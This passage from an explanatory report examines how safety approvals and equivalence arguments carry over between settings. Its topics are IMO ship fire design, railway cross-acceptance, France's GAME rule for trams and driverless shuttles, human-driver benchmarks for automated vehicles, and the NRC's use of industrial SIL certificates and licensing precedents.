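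A building engineer may count on a fire brigade, but at sea the crew are the first firefighters. Heinz notes that SOLAS requires weekly fire drills. If a design assumes that the crew will put out a fire, the calculation has to allow for the possibility that the same people will also be needed to guide passengers to the lifeboats.

### Limits borrowed from research on building fires

The American Bureau of Shipping observed in 2004 that IMO's guidelines gave little information on how to develop criteria or select hazards, so it published its own notes, with a worked example of a carbon dioxide extinguishing system for a containership's hold. In 2016 IMO added numerical criteria for the survival of people on board. Engineers use these criteria to compare the time available for escape with the time required, as they do for buildings.

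| Condition | Limit in IMO's 2016 amendments |
|---|---|
| Air temperature | 60°C at most |
| Radiant heat | 2.5 kilowatts per square metre at most |
| Visibility | at least 10 metres, or 5 metres in spaces of up to 100 square metres |
| Carbon monoxide | 1,200 parts per million at any instant, or 500 over 20 minutes |

These limits are much closer to building practice than the bulkhead criterion. Singapore uses the same limits for air temperature and visibility, but it checks visibility higher up than IMO does. IMO checks the first 2 metres above the deck in public spaces and the first 1.8 metres elsewhere. IMO's technical references include general handbooks of fire engineering and a paper on fire criteria for New Zealand's building code. Borrowing the numbers is reasonable because hot air and carbon monoxide affect passengers and office workers in the same way.

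IMO considers the four limits sufficient where the unusual feature is the geometry, the dimensions or a safety system. New materials may require limits on other gases, such as hydrogen cyanide. If conditions breach a limit before everyone has left the space, the engineer must at least calculate the dose of heat or asphyxiating gas that people receive. The dose must not exceed 0.3 on a standard scale of harmful dose before everyone has left.

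The amendments also address a weakness of pure comparison, since the compliant design may not be very safe. IMO expects the new design to meet the numerical criteria and, where a comparison is appropriate, to be at least as safe as a comparable compliant design. In the notation used earlier, the new risk must satisfy both *r*(N) ≤ *c* and *r*(N) ≤ *r*(R). A new lounge can therefore no longer pass just by matching a compliant lounge that would fill with smoke too early, nor can it pass just by meeting the limits when the compliant lounge is safer than they require. The numerical limits cover only the survival of people in and around the affected space, so the ship's structure and equipment still need their own criteria.

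### Proven ashore, new at sea

IMO's *Guidelines for the Approval of Alternatives and Equivalents* (2013), which apply to ship and system design in general, define a technology as new if it has no documented track record in a given field of application. One of the three kinds of new technology they list is "a proven technology in a new environment". A pump that has worked in hotels for thirty years would therefore count as new technology the first time it was installed on a ship.

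IMO grades novelty from 1 to 4, according to how well proven the technology is and whether the application is known:

| Application | Proven technology | Limited field history | New or unproven technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| New | 2 | 3 | 4 |

A grade 1 design goes through the conventional approval process. For grade 2, the team normally has to identify the hazards and may have to look more closely at those it rates medium or high. For grade 3, the team also estimates frequencies and consequences in broad bands, and may have to analyse the medium and high hazards numerically. For grade 4, the team has to quantify every contribution to the risk, because the design may be too novel to rank its hazards credibly. IMO also recommends an independent review for grade 4, and expects the operator to monitor the system continuously and report to the flag state until there is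 enough experience with it.

A new application adds one point, however different the new environment is. The hotel pump would be graded 2 on both a river ferry and an Arctic tanker. This is acceptable for a rough guide to how much work the applicant should expect, provided the flag state does not treat the grade as a measure of risk. The hazard study still has to identify the hazards from ice, salt and rolling.

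In the plan for testing materials and systems, an applicant may still replace tests with documentation of a track record in "another but relevant field". The technology can nevertheless be called new, because a track record may cover only some of the conditions in the new environment. The hotel pump's record may show how often its motor fails in continuous use, but not how the pump performs in a room that tilts.

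IMO does not define "relevant". It has the flag state ask to what extent the data come from similar industries and how reliable they are. The European air traffic manual described earlier sets much more precise conditions for reusing service experience, and a flag state could usefully ask for the same conditions to be met.

IMO is stricter about replacing hardware with procedures, such as using more frequent patrols instead of a fire barrier. It says that flag states should not normally permit such substitutions. Where several measures would reduce a risk efficiently, it prefers passive ones because they are usually easier to verify and more reliable. The voice alarm that justified a longer walk in the office example would be hard to judge under this policy, because it is equipment rather than a procedure but, unlike the short corridor it replaces, it is not passive.

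### Composite hatch covers on a cargo ship

*Lightweight Composite Approved for Ship* (Marine Link, January 2015) reported that Panama's flag authority had accepted fibre-reinforced plastic hatches in place of steel ones. According to Job, the approval was for the conversion of a 225-metre cargo ship owned by the Danish company Nordic Bulk Carriers. She describes the hatches as the first composite part approved under the alternative design approach, more than twelve years after regulation 17 came into force.

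Composite hatches were attractive because they make a ship lighter, which saves fuel, and do not corrode, so their seals work better and the cargo is less likely to be damaged. But the material can burn, which the steel-based rules are meant to prevent. The classification society DNV GL and fire experts at SP, a Swedish research institute, helped provide the design and the risk assessment. SP had been working since 2004 on methods and information that would allow the approval of combustible composites.

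SP had already used its method on the *Birger Jarl*, a ship designed in 1953 that needed better fire protection. Rebuilding it looked too expensive. TheBigRedGuide reports that SP assessed the fire risk with the method from its composite projects and found a considerably cheaper solution that met the requirements. Sweden notified IMO in August 2011 that it had approved the design, more than three years before anyone approved a composite part.

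The hatch approval had a narrower reach because a hatch cover closes a cargo hold, whereas people would sleep above and below a composite cabin deck, so the fires to analyse and the consequences of failure would be different. Ten years later, *Assessing fire safety of fiber reinforced polymer composite ship structures* (Evegren, 2025) still reported that it had not been possible to replace steel with composite structures on SOLAS ships, and linked this to the assessment of fire safety for such a fundamental change.

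### Approvals that stay with the flag

An approval may not cover a second ship built to the same drawings. Where a delegated body such as a classification society acts for the flag state, IMO's 2013 guidelines make approvals valid only for ships that were under that flag when the approval was issued, which excludes a sister ship that joins the flag later.

An owner who moves an approved ship to another flag also needs a new decision. The new flag state receives the old one's file, including the risk assessments, assumptions and scenarios. It examines the file, decides whether it is acceptable and may ask for an independent validation. Changing flag does not affect how the ship burns, but if approvals transferred automatically, an owner could get one from the most lenient flag state and then register the ship elsewhere.

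IMO wants flag states to share information about the alternative designs they approve. A flag state should report the main assumptions, the criteria, the results and any conditions to IMO, which circulates the report to its member governments. Under the 2013 guidelines, the report should let those governments trace the basis of the decision without infringing intellectual property. In 2001 IMO had already suggested that designers might adapt the documents for future designs. An earlier approval can therefore save a second applicant from inventing the analysis, but the second flag state still has to decide whether that analysis fits the new ship.

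The documents also have to stay on the ship, because later alterations can undermine an approval, as they can in a building. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Review of Regulation 17 Alternative Design Documentation* (2020) gives this risk as the reason for the agency's checks. The Coast Guard keeps a copy of the final documents for foreign ships in its Initial Certificate of Compliance programme and verifies that another is on board. The onboard copy should include the critical assumptions and the requirements for testing, inspection and maintenance. If the operating assumptions change, the flag state may require the owner to repeat the relevant part of the risk assessment.

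### New fuels and ships without crews

The building method is attractive because a new design can be compared with a compliant one, but for alternative fuels there is often no compliant design. According to DNV, classification societies can use IMO's 2013 guidelines where no prescriptive rules exist, an approach that is becoming especially relevant for new fuels. DNV sells such services, so it has an interest in recommending this route. It also offers its own rules for several alternative fuels, which designers can follow before IMO has written any.

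If there is no suitable regulation or other relevant industry standard, IMO allows the applicant and the flag state to agree on an acceptable level of risk. They sort risks into intolerable, negligible and in between, and the applicant must reduce those in between as far as reasonably practicable. This criterion is absolute, even though the guidelines are for "alternatives and equivalents", so the applicant can no longer leave out the factors that both designs share and has to estimate how often leaks and fires will actually happen.

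For a fuel that few ships have used, some of the figures will have to come from industry on land. Suppose a shipyard wants to use a type of ammonia tank with a long record in fertiliser plants. That record may be good evidence of how often the valves leak, but it is poor evidence of how many people a leak would harm, because plant workers can leave the site while passengers may have to shelter a few decks from the leak. Training also has to change, and Jan Solum, a vice president at Royal Caribbean, calls crew training for alternative fuels "an entirely different world".

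An autonomous ship could still be compared with conventional ships, but the comparison would be harder. The fire analysis for a conventional ship includes the crew's response, so removing the crew removes one of the reference ship's protections as well as the people most at risk. If nobody is on board, calculating escape time has no purpose, and the criteria for the ship's structure, the environment and other vessels become more important. Unproven control software in this new application would be grade 4 on IMO's scale.

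## Railway comparison rules applied to driverless road vehicles

IMO lets each flag state decide how relevant experience from another industry is. European railway law is more explicit about when one system may serve as the reference for another and what the applicant must do about differences between them. France has since extended its own railway comparison rule to driverless road vehicles, whose designers often have no earlier automated system to compare them with.

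### Four conditions for a reference system

The European Commission's conditions for a railway reference system, introduced earlier, are:

1. acceptable safety, proven in use, that would still earn approval in the member state receiving the new system
2. similar functions and interfaces
3. similar operational conditions
4. similar environmental conditions

Suppose a railway wants automatic barriers for a level crossing on a coastal main line, and uses as its reference a model that has worked for fifteen years on an inland branch. The first condition fails if the authority now requires obstacle detectors and the old crossing has none, however good its record. The second fails if the old barriers respond to a circuit in the track and the new ones to a radio message. The third is in doubt if the branch has four trains a day and the main line has ten an hour, because motorists who wait longer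 are more likely to drive around a barrier. The fourth is also in doubt, because salt in the sea air could corrode the motors.

The proposer makes the comparison hazard by hazard. The inland crossing might be a good reference for the risk that a barrier comes down on a car, but a poor one for the risk that it doesn't come down. For the hazards that a valid reference covers, the proposer may treat the risk as acceptable without estimating it and derive the safety requirements from the reference system's safety analyses or accident record.

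If the old crossing would no longer be approved, it cannot be the reference, and the proposer must use another system, a recognised code of practice or an explicit estimate of the risk. If the reference is sound but the new system deviates from it, the proposer must show in one of these ways that the new system is still at least as safe. If the deviation is exposure to salt, for example, another crossing by the sea could supply the missing evidence. If the proposer cannot show this level of safety, they must add protective measures for the deviation and justify them by a code or an explicit estimate.

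The first condition makes it hard to use a reference from outside the railway. A factory gate, for example, would have to qualify for approval as railway equipment. Codes of practice transfer more easily. A code should be widely recognised in the railway domain, but a proposer may use one that isn't if they can justify it to the independent assessor.

A proposer who relies on a reference system may limit the search for hazards to checking that the reference is relevant and listing how the new system deviates from it. This saves a lot of work, but the new system's safety then depends on the list being complete. Small changes can also add up, so a proposer deciding whether a change is significant enough for the full process must also count recent safety-related changes that seemed insignificant individually.

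The Commission sets a stricter test for carrying over an earlier assessment than for using a reference system. Once one assessor has reported on a system and a railway has accepted it, no other assessor may question that report for the same system. But the proposer must show that the acceptance criteria were equivalent and that the functional, operational and environmental conditions are the same, whereas a reference system needs only similar conditions.

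### Seven steps of cross-acceptance

In railway engineering, "cross-acceptance" means using an approval from one country or application in another. In practice, this usually involves a good deal of further assessment. Under the strongest definition, however, which appears in RNE's railway glossary entry *Cross-acceptance* (2025), a product that one authority has accepted is acceptable to the others without further assessment.

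The European standards body CENELEC described the process in CENELEC's *Railway applications* (2007), a guide to accepting signalling equipment in a new setting. It called the setting of the original approval the native context and the new one the target context. CENELEC withdrew the guide in October 2018, but engineers still refer to it. Abbott Risk Consulting's *iESM Volume 2* (2022), a handbook on railway safety engineering, lists its steps:

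1. Make a credible safety case for the native application.
2. Specify the target environment and application.
3. Identify the key differences between the two.
4. Specify the technical, operational and procedural adaptations that those differences call for.
5. Assess the risks that come from the differences.
6. Make a credible case that the adaptations control those risks.
7. Assemble the cross-acceptance case, either for a type of application or for one installation.

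Approval of the native system by a recognised authority is normally enough for the first step if the criteria were at least as strict as those in the target country. A long service record can replace the approval if it shows statistically that the system meets the criteria. For the third step, engineers compare the software, the neighbouring equipment, the climate, the pattern of use, and how people operate and maintain the system. They also have to find assumptions that nobody wrote down because everyone in the native country shared them.

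The method saves effort because the remaining steps concern only the differences. The applicant generally has to show that these differences do not raise the risk. Where the law requires people to do everything reasonably practicable, the applicant must also take any reasonable opportunity the differences create to lower the risk. For example, if the target railway already has a good radio network, an extra warning to drivers may cost so little that leaving it out would be hard to defend.

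Abbott Risk Consulting warns that analysing the differences can take more work than starting from first principles, and that engineers generally should not attempt cross-acceptance unless the differences are small. The applicant also cannot use the method without accurate information about how railways have used the native product.

Hessami (2003), in *Principles of Cross Acceptance in Mission Critical Systems*, proposed seven principles and called them universal. CENELEC's guide repeats his description of cross-acceptance almost word for word. The principles are universal in the sense that none of them mentions a railway. But a product that moves between industries will rarely meet the advice to keep the differences small, so the principles should transfer to other industries much more often than the approvals do.

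### Signals that went dark

British railways have tried several times to adopt foreign interlockings, the equipment that stops signallers from setting conflicting routes for trains. Rail Engineer's *Cross Acceptance of Systems and Equipment* reports on Professor Rod Muttram's lecture about these attempts. One attempt was the installation of Ansaldo's ACC system at Manchester South, on the line between Cheadle Hulme and Crewe. When the system failed, it turned its signals off, whereas British practice requires them to turn red. The signals also did not meet the British brightness specification.

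A dark signal can be safe on a railway where every driver knows where the signals are and stops at an unlit one. On a railway where drivers expect a failed signal to show red, one may pass a dark signal at night without noticing it. The equipment would behave identically on both railways, and years of good service on the first would not help anyone predict the accident on the second. An engineer who compared only the hardware would miss the difference, because safety also depends on the drivers' rule book.

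Engineers could adapt the system to show red, but the original safety case would no longer cover the modified part. The railway could instead teach its drivers a new rule, but they would then have to remember which convention applied on which stretch of line. In either case, the sixth step requires new evidence that the adaptation works.

Operating rules also caused serious problems for a Siemens interlocking at Portsmouth and a Bombardier one at Horsham, where the railway eventually abandoned the scheme. An American interlocking, ElectroLogIXS, did better. The engineering company Atkins first installed it at Old Oak Common, a large depot for London's Elizabeth line, and then on passenger routes such as the Shepperton branch. Approval involved modifications for British interfaces and was not cheap, but Rail Engineer says cross-acceptance principles made it easier. A depot is also a lower-risk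 place to start, because trains move slowly there.

One successful transfer does not guarantee the next. Bombardier developed its CityFlo 650 train control system for Pittsburgh and moved it to the Madrid metro, partly through cross-acceptance and partly through shadow running, in which a new system runs alongside the old one without controlling trains. A later transfer to London Underground failed because there were doubts about the system's maturity and it could not meet the Underground's older specifications.

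Cross-acceptance has not become the norm in Europe. A new user needs full details of the software, which suppliers are reluctant to share, and according to the article, Europe has 27 sets of operating rules. The article also says the safety-approval industry would lose much of its work if cross-acceptance spread. That may be true, but it does not mean the checks at Manchester South were unnecessary.

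### France's "globally at least equivalent"

French law requires safety comparisons for whole transport systems as well as for equipment. Under the principle "globalement au moins équivalent", or GAME, a new metro or tram system must be at least as safe overall as existing ones. A decree of March 2017 on guided public transport sets the current wording. The comparison may be with the existing level of safety or with the level that comparable systems achieve, and it covers passengers, staff and third parties. *Guide d’application relatif au principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022), by STRMTG, the government's technical service for ski lifts and guided transport, explains how to apply the principle.

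The reference gets stricter over time. Designers must account for changes in good engineering practice and for experience with the comparable systems, so an exact copy of a 1990s tramway might fail the test even if it were as safe as the original.

The word "globally" allows designers to make up for a weakness in one piece of equipment with a strength in another, or with a maintenance or operating rule. But they may not offset a higher risk of collective accidents, such as derailments or fires, with a lower risk of individual ones, such as trams hitting pedestrians. STRMTG cites the severity of collective accidents and their effect in the media.

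Designers also may not claim credit for people who switch from cars to the new system. Suppose a cheap tram design would cause two more deaths per decade than existing tramways, but would take enough cars off the road to prevent five. The design would fail, even though the city would be safer with the tram than without it. STRMTG argues that allowing such credit would inevitably lower the safety of guided transport. The rule is a policy choice more than a finding about risk, and a city that could afford only the cheap tram would have reason to object.

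Designers must follow any mandatory technical rules. Beyond those, they can show conformity with good engineering practice, compare the design with an existing system, or analyse the risks explicitly. STRMTG suggests comparison only where no applicable standards of good practice exist. The existing system must have a good operating record and be accepted by the state, and the designers must know its limits and conditions of use thoroughly. They must also justify why their list of differences is complete, and describe the whole new system as well as the parts that differ.

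Even if every part of the new system has a good reference, the designers still have work to do, because the system as a whole may not be safe. A metro, for example, can be unsafe even if its trains, signals and platforms are each safe. STRMTG regards each transport system as unique because its parts connect with one another and with their surroundings in their own way.

### From trams to driverless shuttles

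France extended the GAME principle to automated road transport through a decree of 29 June 2021, which implemented an ordinance on criminal liability for self-driving vehicles (STRMTG, 2022). The principle applies to driverless services on set routes or in set zones, such as a shuttle between a station and a hospital. The rules now cover goods as well as passengers. The current guidance is STRMTG's *Guide d’application relatif au principe GAME pour les STRA* (2025).

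The new legal text closely follows the one for trams but adds a reference to traffic conditions that are reasonably foreseeable on the route. STRMTG takes its definition of a hazard from the European railway regulation. The rules for driverless road vehicles therefore take the form of their acceptance criterion and much of their method from rail. Rail approvals do not transfer, and a tram operator's safety record does not make a shuttle acceptable.

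The addition about traffic matters because a shuttle shares the street with cyclists, delivery vans and children, whereas other people rarely enter a metro's track. STRMTG therefore requires a separate safety analysis of every route, in which the operator has to show that the route suits the technical system and that the system can handle the situations that arise there. A shuttle that has worked well for years on one street needs a new analysis for another, because a school gate or a blind corner may produce situations that never arose on the first.

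Designers of driverless vehicles often cannot find a comparable system. If they establish that none exists, either for the whole system or for one of its parts, the French transport code allows them to determine the level of safety through a specific study that follows good engineering practice. STRMTG's *Technical Guide for “GAME” demonstration for ARTS* calls this a "type 3" detailed risk analysis, which is meant for innovative equipment or functions that have neither an applicable standard for the complete system nor an acceptable reference.

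A shuttle may need several kinds of argument at once. Its designers might compare the doors with those of a driverless metro and show that the brakes meet a vehicle standard. They might find no suitable automated reference for the software that recognises pedestrians, and have to analyse the risk directly. This is sensible, but the comparison then covers only the familiar parts and not the software that makes the vehicle new. The law states the GAME principle in one sentence, while STRMTG's *Guide technique relatif à la démonstration « GAME » pour les STRA* (2025) takes 122 pages to explain how to demonstrate it.

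An explicit analysis also needs a criterion for acceptable risk, which somebody must choose when there is no reference system to compare against. For road vehicles, the usual candidate is comparison with a human driver.

### The human driver as reference

Human drivers fit the railway's four conditions badly, even though they do the same job on the same roads and governments have counted their fatal crashes for decades. The functions are similar, but a person looks through a windscreen and makes eye contact at crossings, whereas an automated system relies on sensors. Human crash statistics include crashes on icy mountain roads and on motorways at night, where a city robotaxi may never drive. The first condition, proof of an acceptable level of safety, is the hardest to meet. Societies tolerate the deaths that human drivers cause, but this does not prove that the level of safety is acceptable,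 and a regulator might well refuse a machine with the same record.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the EU. The figure usually cited in connection with it is 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours. This figure is derived from existing road accidents and is indicative, not a binding limit. It is an aggregate criterion, counting deaths from all causes together.

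The railway limit of one failure in a billion hours applies to a single technical function, while the limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour applies to a whole vehicle. The two can't be compared directly, although the vehicle limit looks a hundred times more lenient. If a vehicle had a hundred functions, each of which failed once in a billion hours and killed one person each time, it would reach exactly 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour.

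Measuring risk per hour also favours slower vehicles. A car that averages 100 kilometres per hour would meet the figure with one death per billion kilometres, while a shuttle that averages 15 kilometres per hour could cause nearly seven deaths over the same distance and still meet it. Passengers choose between ways of making a particular journey, so the rate per kilometre may be more useful to them.

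A fall in total deaths can also hide a rise in deaths among one group. If an automated car halved deaths among its occupants but doubled them among pedestrians, the total could fall while people who never chose to use the car became less safe. The French rule against offsetting collective accidents with individual ones would not prevent this, because the occupant and pedestrian deaths would both count as individual accidents. To prevent it, a regulator would have to set separate limits for occupants and other road users.

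Britain's reference is a careful and competent human driver rather than an average one. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to set safety principles aimed at making automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent drivers, and making roads in Great Britain safer than they would be without these vehicles. British courts already use a competent and careful driver as the standard for how people ought to drive when they decide whether someone drove carelessly.

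### Average drivers and careful drivers

The argument for using the average driver as the benchmark is that automated vehicles will replace real drivers, including drunk and exhausted ones. If the vehicles cause fewer deaths than those drivers, they save lives, and a stricter standard would delay that benefit. The average is also much easier to calculate, because nobody keeps separate statistics for careful drivers.

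The main objection is that a small number of dangerous drivers can raise the average a great deal. These figures are invented:

| | Share of driving | Deaths per 10 million hours |
|---|---|---|
| Careful drivers | 90% | 0.5 |
| Dangerous drivers | 10% | 5.5 |
| All human drivers | 100% | 1.0 |
| Automated vehicle | – | 0.8 |

In this example, the automated vehicle is 20% safer than the average driver and 60% more dangerous than a careful one. If it replaces an equal share of every kind of human driving, deaths in the traffic it replaces fall by 20%. If it replaces only sober taxi drivers who know the city, deaths on those trips rise by 60%. If it replaces only people who would have driven home drunk, deaths on those trips fall by 85%. The vehicle saves lives only if more than 6% of the driving it replaces is dangerous driving of this last kind.

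The argument for the average therefore depends on an assumption about who will use the vehicles, which cannot be tested by measuring how safe the vehicles are. The French rule for trams avoids this problem by giving a new system no credit for the travellers it attracts. The same reasoning would require comparing a driverless bus with a conventional bus driven by a trained driver, which is a stricter test than comparing it with private cars.

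Requiring driverless cars only to beat the average driver may also be unfair. A careful driver who switches to a car that is merely better than average takes on more risk so that total risk can fall. A pedestrian killed in a crash that any attentive person would have avoided gets no benefit from a drunk driver having been kept from driving. Supporters of the average-driver standard can answer that pedestrians already face drunk drivers, and did not consent to that either.

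The careful driver's worst weakness as a reference is that nobody can observe one. An analyst could remove crashes involving alcohol, speeding or fatigue from the statistics, but would also have to remove the hours people drove in those ways without crashing, which few records show. An analyst could instead define a model driver and compare responses in particular situations. Suppose a child steps out 25 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour. A model driver who takes one second to react, then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, hits the child at about 22 kilometres per hour. A system that reacts in half a second and brakes equally hard stops after 21 metres. But this comparison assumes that the system recognises the child, as a careful driver would even if the child were wearing an unusual costume.

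The two British aims make up for some of each other's weaknesses. A vehicle that is safer than an average that includes drunk drivers can still fail the first aim. A vehicle that drives impeccably can fail the second if, for example, other motorists keep running into the back of it. However, a manufacturer has to satisfy both aims, and the first has no agreed number.

### Too few deaths to count

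Deaths are too rare for a trial to confirm equivalence before approval, whichever driver is the reference. A trial fleet of 1,000 vehicles that each drive 3,000 hours a year covers three million hours. At 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, the expected number of deaths is 0.3 a year, and the chance of a year without one is 74%. A fleet three times as dangerous would still have a 41% chance of a year without a death, so one such year does little to distinguish the two. Showing with 95% confidence that the vehicles meet the 10⁻⁷ rate would take about thirty million hours without a death, or ten years for this fleet.

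Showing that a vehicle is safer than the reference takes much longer. To distinguish a vehicle that is 20% safer from one that is equally safe, the manufacturer would need over half a billion hours, or more than 160 years with the same fleet. A fleet of 100,000 vehicles would cover thirty million hours in about five weeks, but only after the regulator had allowed them all onto the road.

The hours also have to be comparable. A manufacturer may update its software every few weeks, and after each update the earlier hours may no longer count. The European air traffic conditions for reusing service experience would exclude any hours driven on software that differs too much from the current version. The human figure also needs adjusting to cover the same kinds of road, weather and time of day.

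Minor crashes are more common than fatal ones, so comparing their rates takes less time. However, drivers often don't report a scraped bumper, whereas a company may log every contact, which makes its automated vehicles look worse than they are. The ratio of minor to fatal crashes may also differ between automated vehicles and human drivers. An automated vehicle could avoid nearly all parking scrapes but still, on rare occasions, fail to detect a pedestrian while travelling at full speed. Its minor crash rate would then make it look safer than it is.

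Regulators therefore also rely on tests of particular situations and on how the manufacturer manages safety. In March 2026, the European Commission (2026) amended the EU rules for automated vehicles to require manufacturers to make arrangements that extend their safety management to every organisation involved in developing, making or deploying the driving system, including suppliers.

The United Nations' forum for vehicle regulations has taken a similar direction, adopting the first international rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers must run a safety management system and present a safety case that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the text is UN Regulation No. 185 and covers cars, buses and goods vehicles, among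 others. Governments have six months to object to a new UN regulation, so this one cannot enter into force before the end of 2026.

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) presents the rules as a way to prevent fragmented national approaches. Countries that apply a UN regulation normally recognise one another's approvals under it. The motoring federation FIA welcomed the rules, but its advocacy director, Stefano Ammirati, said in FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that they should not count as "definitive validation" of the technology.

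For driverless services in France, STRMTG treats vehicle approval as a precondition for the safety demonstration and accepts the approval results as input, but says that approval cannot replace analysis of the whole system. An operator using an approved shuttle still has to analyse the route.

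## Industrial certificates, earlier licences and foreign approvals in nuclear regulation

A French operator who uses an approved shuttle has to do only part of the analysis, because someone else has already examined the vehicle. Nuclear regulators often have to decide how much work an existing approval can save. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, has written procedures for using certificates from other industries, its own past decisions and authorisations by other government departments.

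### What a safety integrity level covers

Refineries and chemical plants use electronic safety systems, such as one that closes a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. IEC 61508, the international standard for such systems, sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). Each level sets a range for the probability that a function fails when needed, if it acts only when something goes wrong, or for dangerous failures per hour, if it works continuously.

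| Level | Probability of failure when needed | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

A shut-off function that fails once in 200 attempts is within SIL 2. If the pressure in a tank with this function gets too high twice a year, the tank will go unprotected about once a century. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the tank contains and who works beside it, so an engineer has to choose the level for each application.

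The level also applies to the whole function, from the sensor to the valve. If the sensor fails once in 500 demands, the controller once in 1,000 and the valve once in 80, the function fails about once in 65 demands. The function therefore reaches only SIL 1, although the controller on its own would be good enough for a SIL 2 function. A buyer can't infer the function's level from "SIL 2" on the controller's certificate.

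These probabilities describe hardware that wears out or breaks at random. A software error, however, is in every copy of the program, and every copy will fail if the same conditions arise. IEC 61508 deals with such errors mainly by setting requirements for how the manufacturer specifies, writes and checks the software.

Manufacturers can hire a certifying body to confirm that a product meets the standard. The certifier examines the hardware and software design, the manufacturing controls, the product's ability to detect its own faults and its record in the field. It then issues a certificate and a report. The product's safety manual lists the conditions of use that the owner must maintain for the predicted failure rate to hold.

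### Using the certificate in a reactor

American nuclear plants traditionally bought safety equipment from manufacturers that ran a nuclear quality programme. A plant may also buy an ordinary industrial product if it first puts the product through "dedication", a process meant to give reasonable assurance that the product will perform its safety function. The NRC then treats the product as equivalent to one made under the nuclear programme, which makes dedication a form of equivalence argument.

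The buyer starts by identifying the characteristics that matter to safety. The buyer of a digital controller can measure its dimensions and time its responses. But the nuclear industry's trade association noted in draft guidance that dependability is a separate type of characteristic for digital equipment (NEI, 2017). Tests and inspections alone can't establish dependability, because it depends heavily on how the manufacturer developed the software.

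Under guidance from 1996, the buyer sends a team of specialists to survey the manufacturer's processes, and also reviews the design and operating history. The September 2022 version of the NRC's *Dedication of Commercial-Grade Digital Instrumentation and Control Items*, prepared for its safety advisers, acknowledges that this takes a great deal of engineering judgement and that reviewers may reach different results.

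In NEI 17-06, NEI proposed that buyers use the SIL certificate instead of surveying the manufacturer themselves, because a certifier has already examined the same development process. The NRC (2022) announced in November 2022 that it had endorsed this approach, with clarifications, in Regulatory Guide 1.250. Before endorsing it, NRC staff reviewed the standard and watched the American accreditation body assess exida, a company that certifies safety equipment. They concluded that the certification process had many parallels to the nuclear quality requirements and was a reliable way to verify dependability.

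The certificate stands for the dependability part of the evidence only. According to the NRC, the buyer still has to do the following:

- Verify that the certifier has accreditation under the international recognition arrangement, because some unaccredited companies also offer SIL certificates.
- Evaluate the certifier's service by observing its accreditation or one of its certifications, and repeat the observation every three years.
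- Confirm each certificate with the company that issued it, in case it has expired or somebody has forged it.
- If the manufacturer used a later edition of IEC 61508 than the 2010 one that the NRC reviewed, check that the relevant requirements have not changed.
- Verify the product's other important characteristics and its suitability for the intended use in the plant.

Several plants may share an evaluation of a certifier if it covers all their needs and each plant receives the records. But each plant is still responsible for making sure the evaluation is adequate, so it can't defend a poor one by saying that another plant accepted it.

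Differences between industries are most likely to cause trouble when assessing suitability. A factory may want a controller with a wireless port so that technicians can adjust it without stopping the production line. In a reactor, the same port could let someone change a safety setting, by mistake or on purpose. The plant needs evidence that the port cannot operate, but the certifier may have confirmed only that it works correctly. The 1996 guidance therefore stresses requirements for unused, unintended and prohibited functions.

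### Two billion hours without a shared software failure

Parallels between two quality programmes do not prove that certified products fail rarely, so the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research organisation funded largely by utilities, examined field failure data from other industries. The data covered SIL-certified programmable controllers with more than two billion combined hours of operation. EPRI found no case in which a fault in the controllers' basic software had caused several of them to fail together.

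Shared software failures matter because nuclear plants rely on redundancy. Suppose either of two controllers can shut down a reactor, and each fails once in 1,000 demands. If they fail independently, both will fail on about one demand in a million. If one in a hundred of each controller's failures comes from a software fault that disables both, both will fail on about eleven demands in a million. Adding a third identical controller would barely help, since the same fault would disable it too.

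If the two billion hours are comparable and operators reported every relevant failure, the absence of failures shows with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1.5 per billion hours. This is strong evidence about how the controllers perform in ordinary operation, and much more than the nuclear industry could have gathered alone. *Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (Liu, Ma and Lane, 2026) reports that the reliability of digital control systems in nuclear plants is still hard to quantify, partly because operating experience is limited and engineers classify failures inconsistently.

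The figure is less informative about emergencies. If industrial plants used an emergency function once every 10,000 hours, two billion hours would contain 200,000 demands. If none of those demands led to a failure, the probability of failure per demand would be below about 1 in 67,000. If no plant used the function, the record would not meet EUROCONTROL's conditions for reusing service experience, however many hours it covered.

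Many of the hours also test the same conditions. A thousand controllers doing the same job in similar refineries receive similar inputs, so they are less likely to expose an unusual software error than a thousand doing different jobs. A reactor may produce a combination of signals that none of them has received.

EPRI's result also concerns the software that comes with the controller. The plant's engineers still have to write the instructions that tell it when to shut down the reactor, and if they enter the wrong temperature limit, every controller will apply it. The NRC concluded more cautiously that industry studies indicate certified devices should have a low probability of failure on demand and be relatively free of design flaws. That is enough to justify replacing one survey of the manufacturer, but it would not justify skipping the analysis of what the controller does in the plant.

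### The NRC's own precedents

An operator that wants to change its plant's licence, for instance to test a pump less often, usually has to apply to the NRC for an amendment. Operators of other plants may already have made the same request. The NRC's *License Amendment Review Procedures* (2020), a staff instruction known as LIC-101, explains how reviewers should use these earlier cases.

Applicants often say whether their request follows a precedent, although the regulations do not require it. The NRC project manager can look at earlier reviews to see which technical branches should take part. If there is a good precedent, the project manager may do the technical review personally instead of sending it to specialists. Managers also consider the savings expected from precedent when they check the hours reviewers charge.

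Reviewers must confirm that the precedent is appropriate for the new request and that its technical content and findings meet current expectations. They must use the final safety evaluation (the NRC's written explanation of its decision), not an earlier draft. The NRC also tells them to replace information about the old plant with information about the new one. Copying an evaluation saves time, but details about the old plant, such as its cooling water, can look plausible in the new evaluation.

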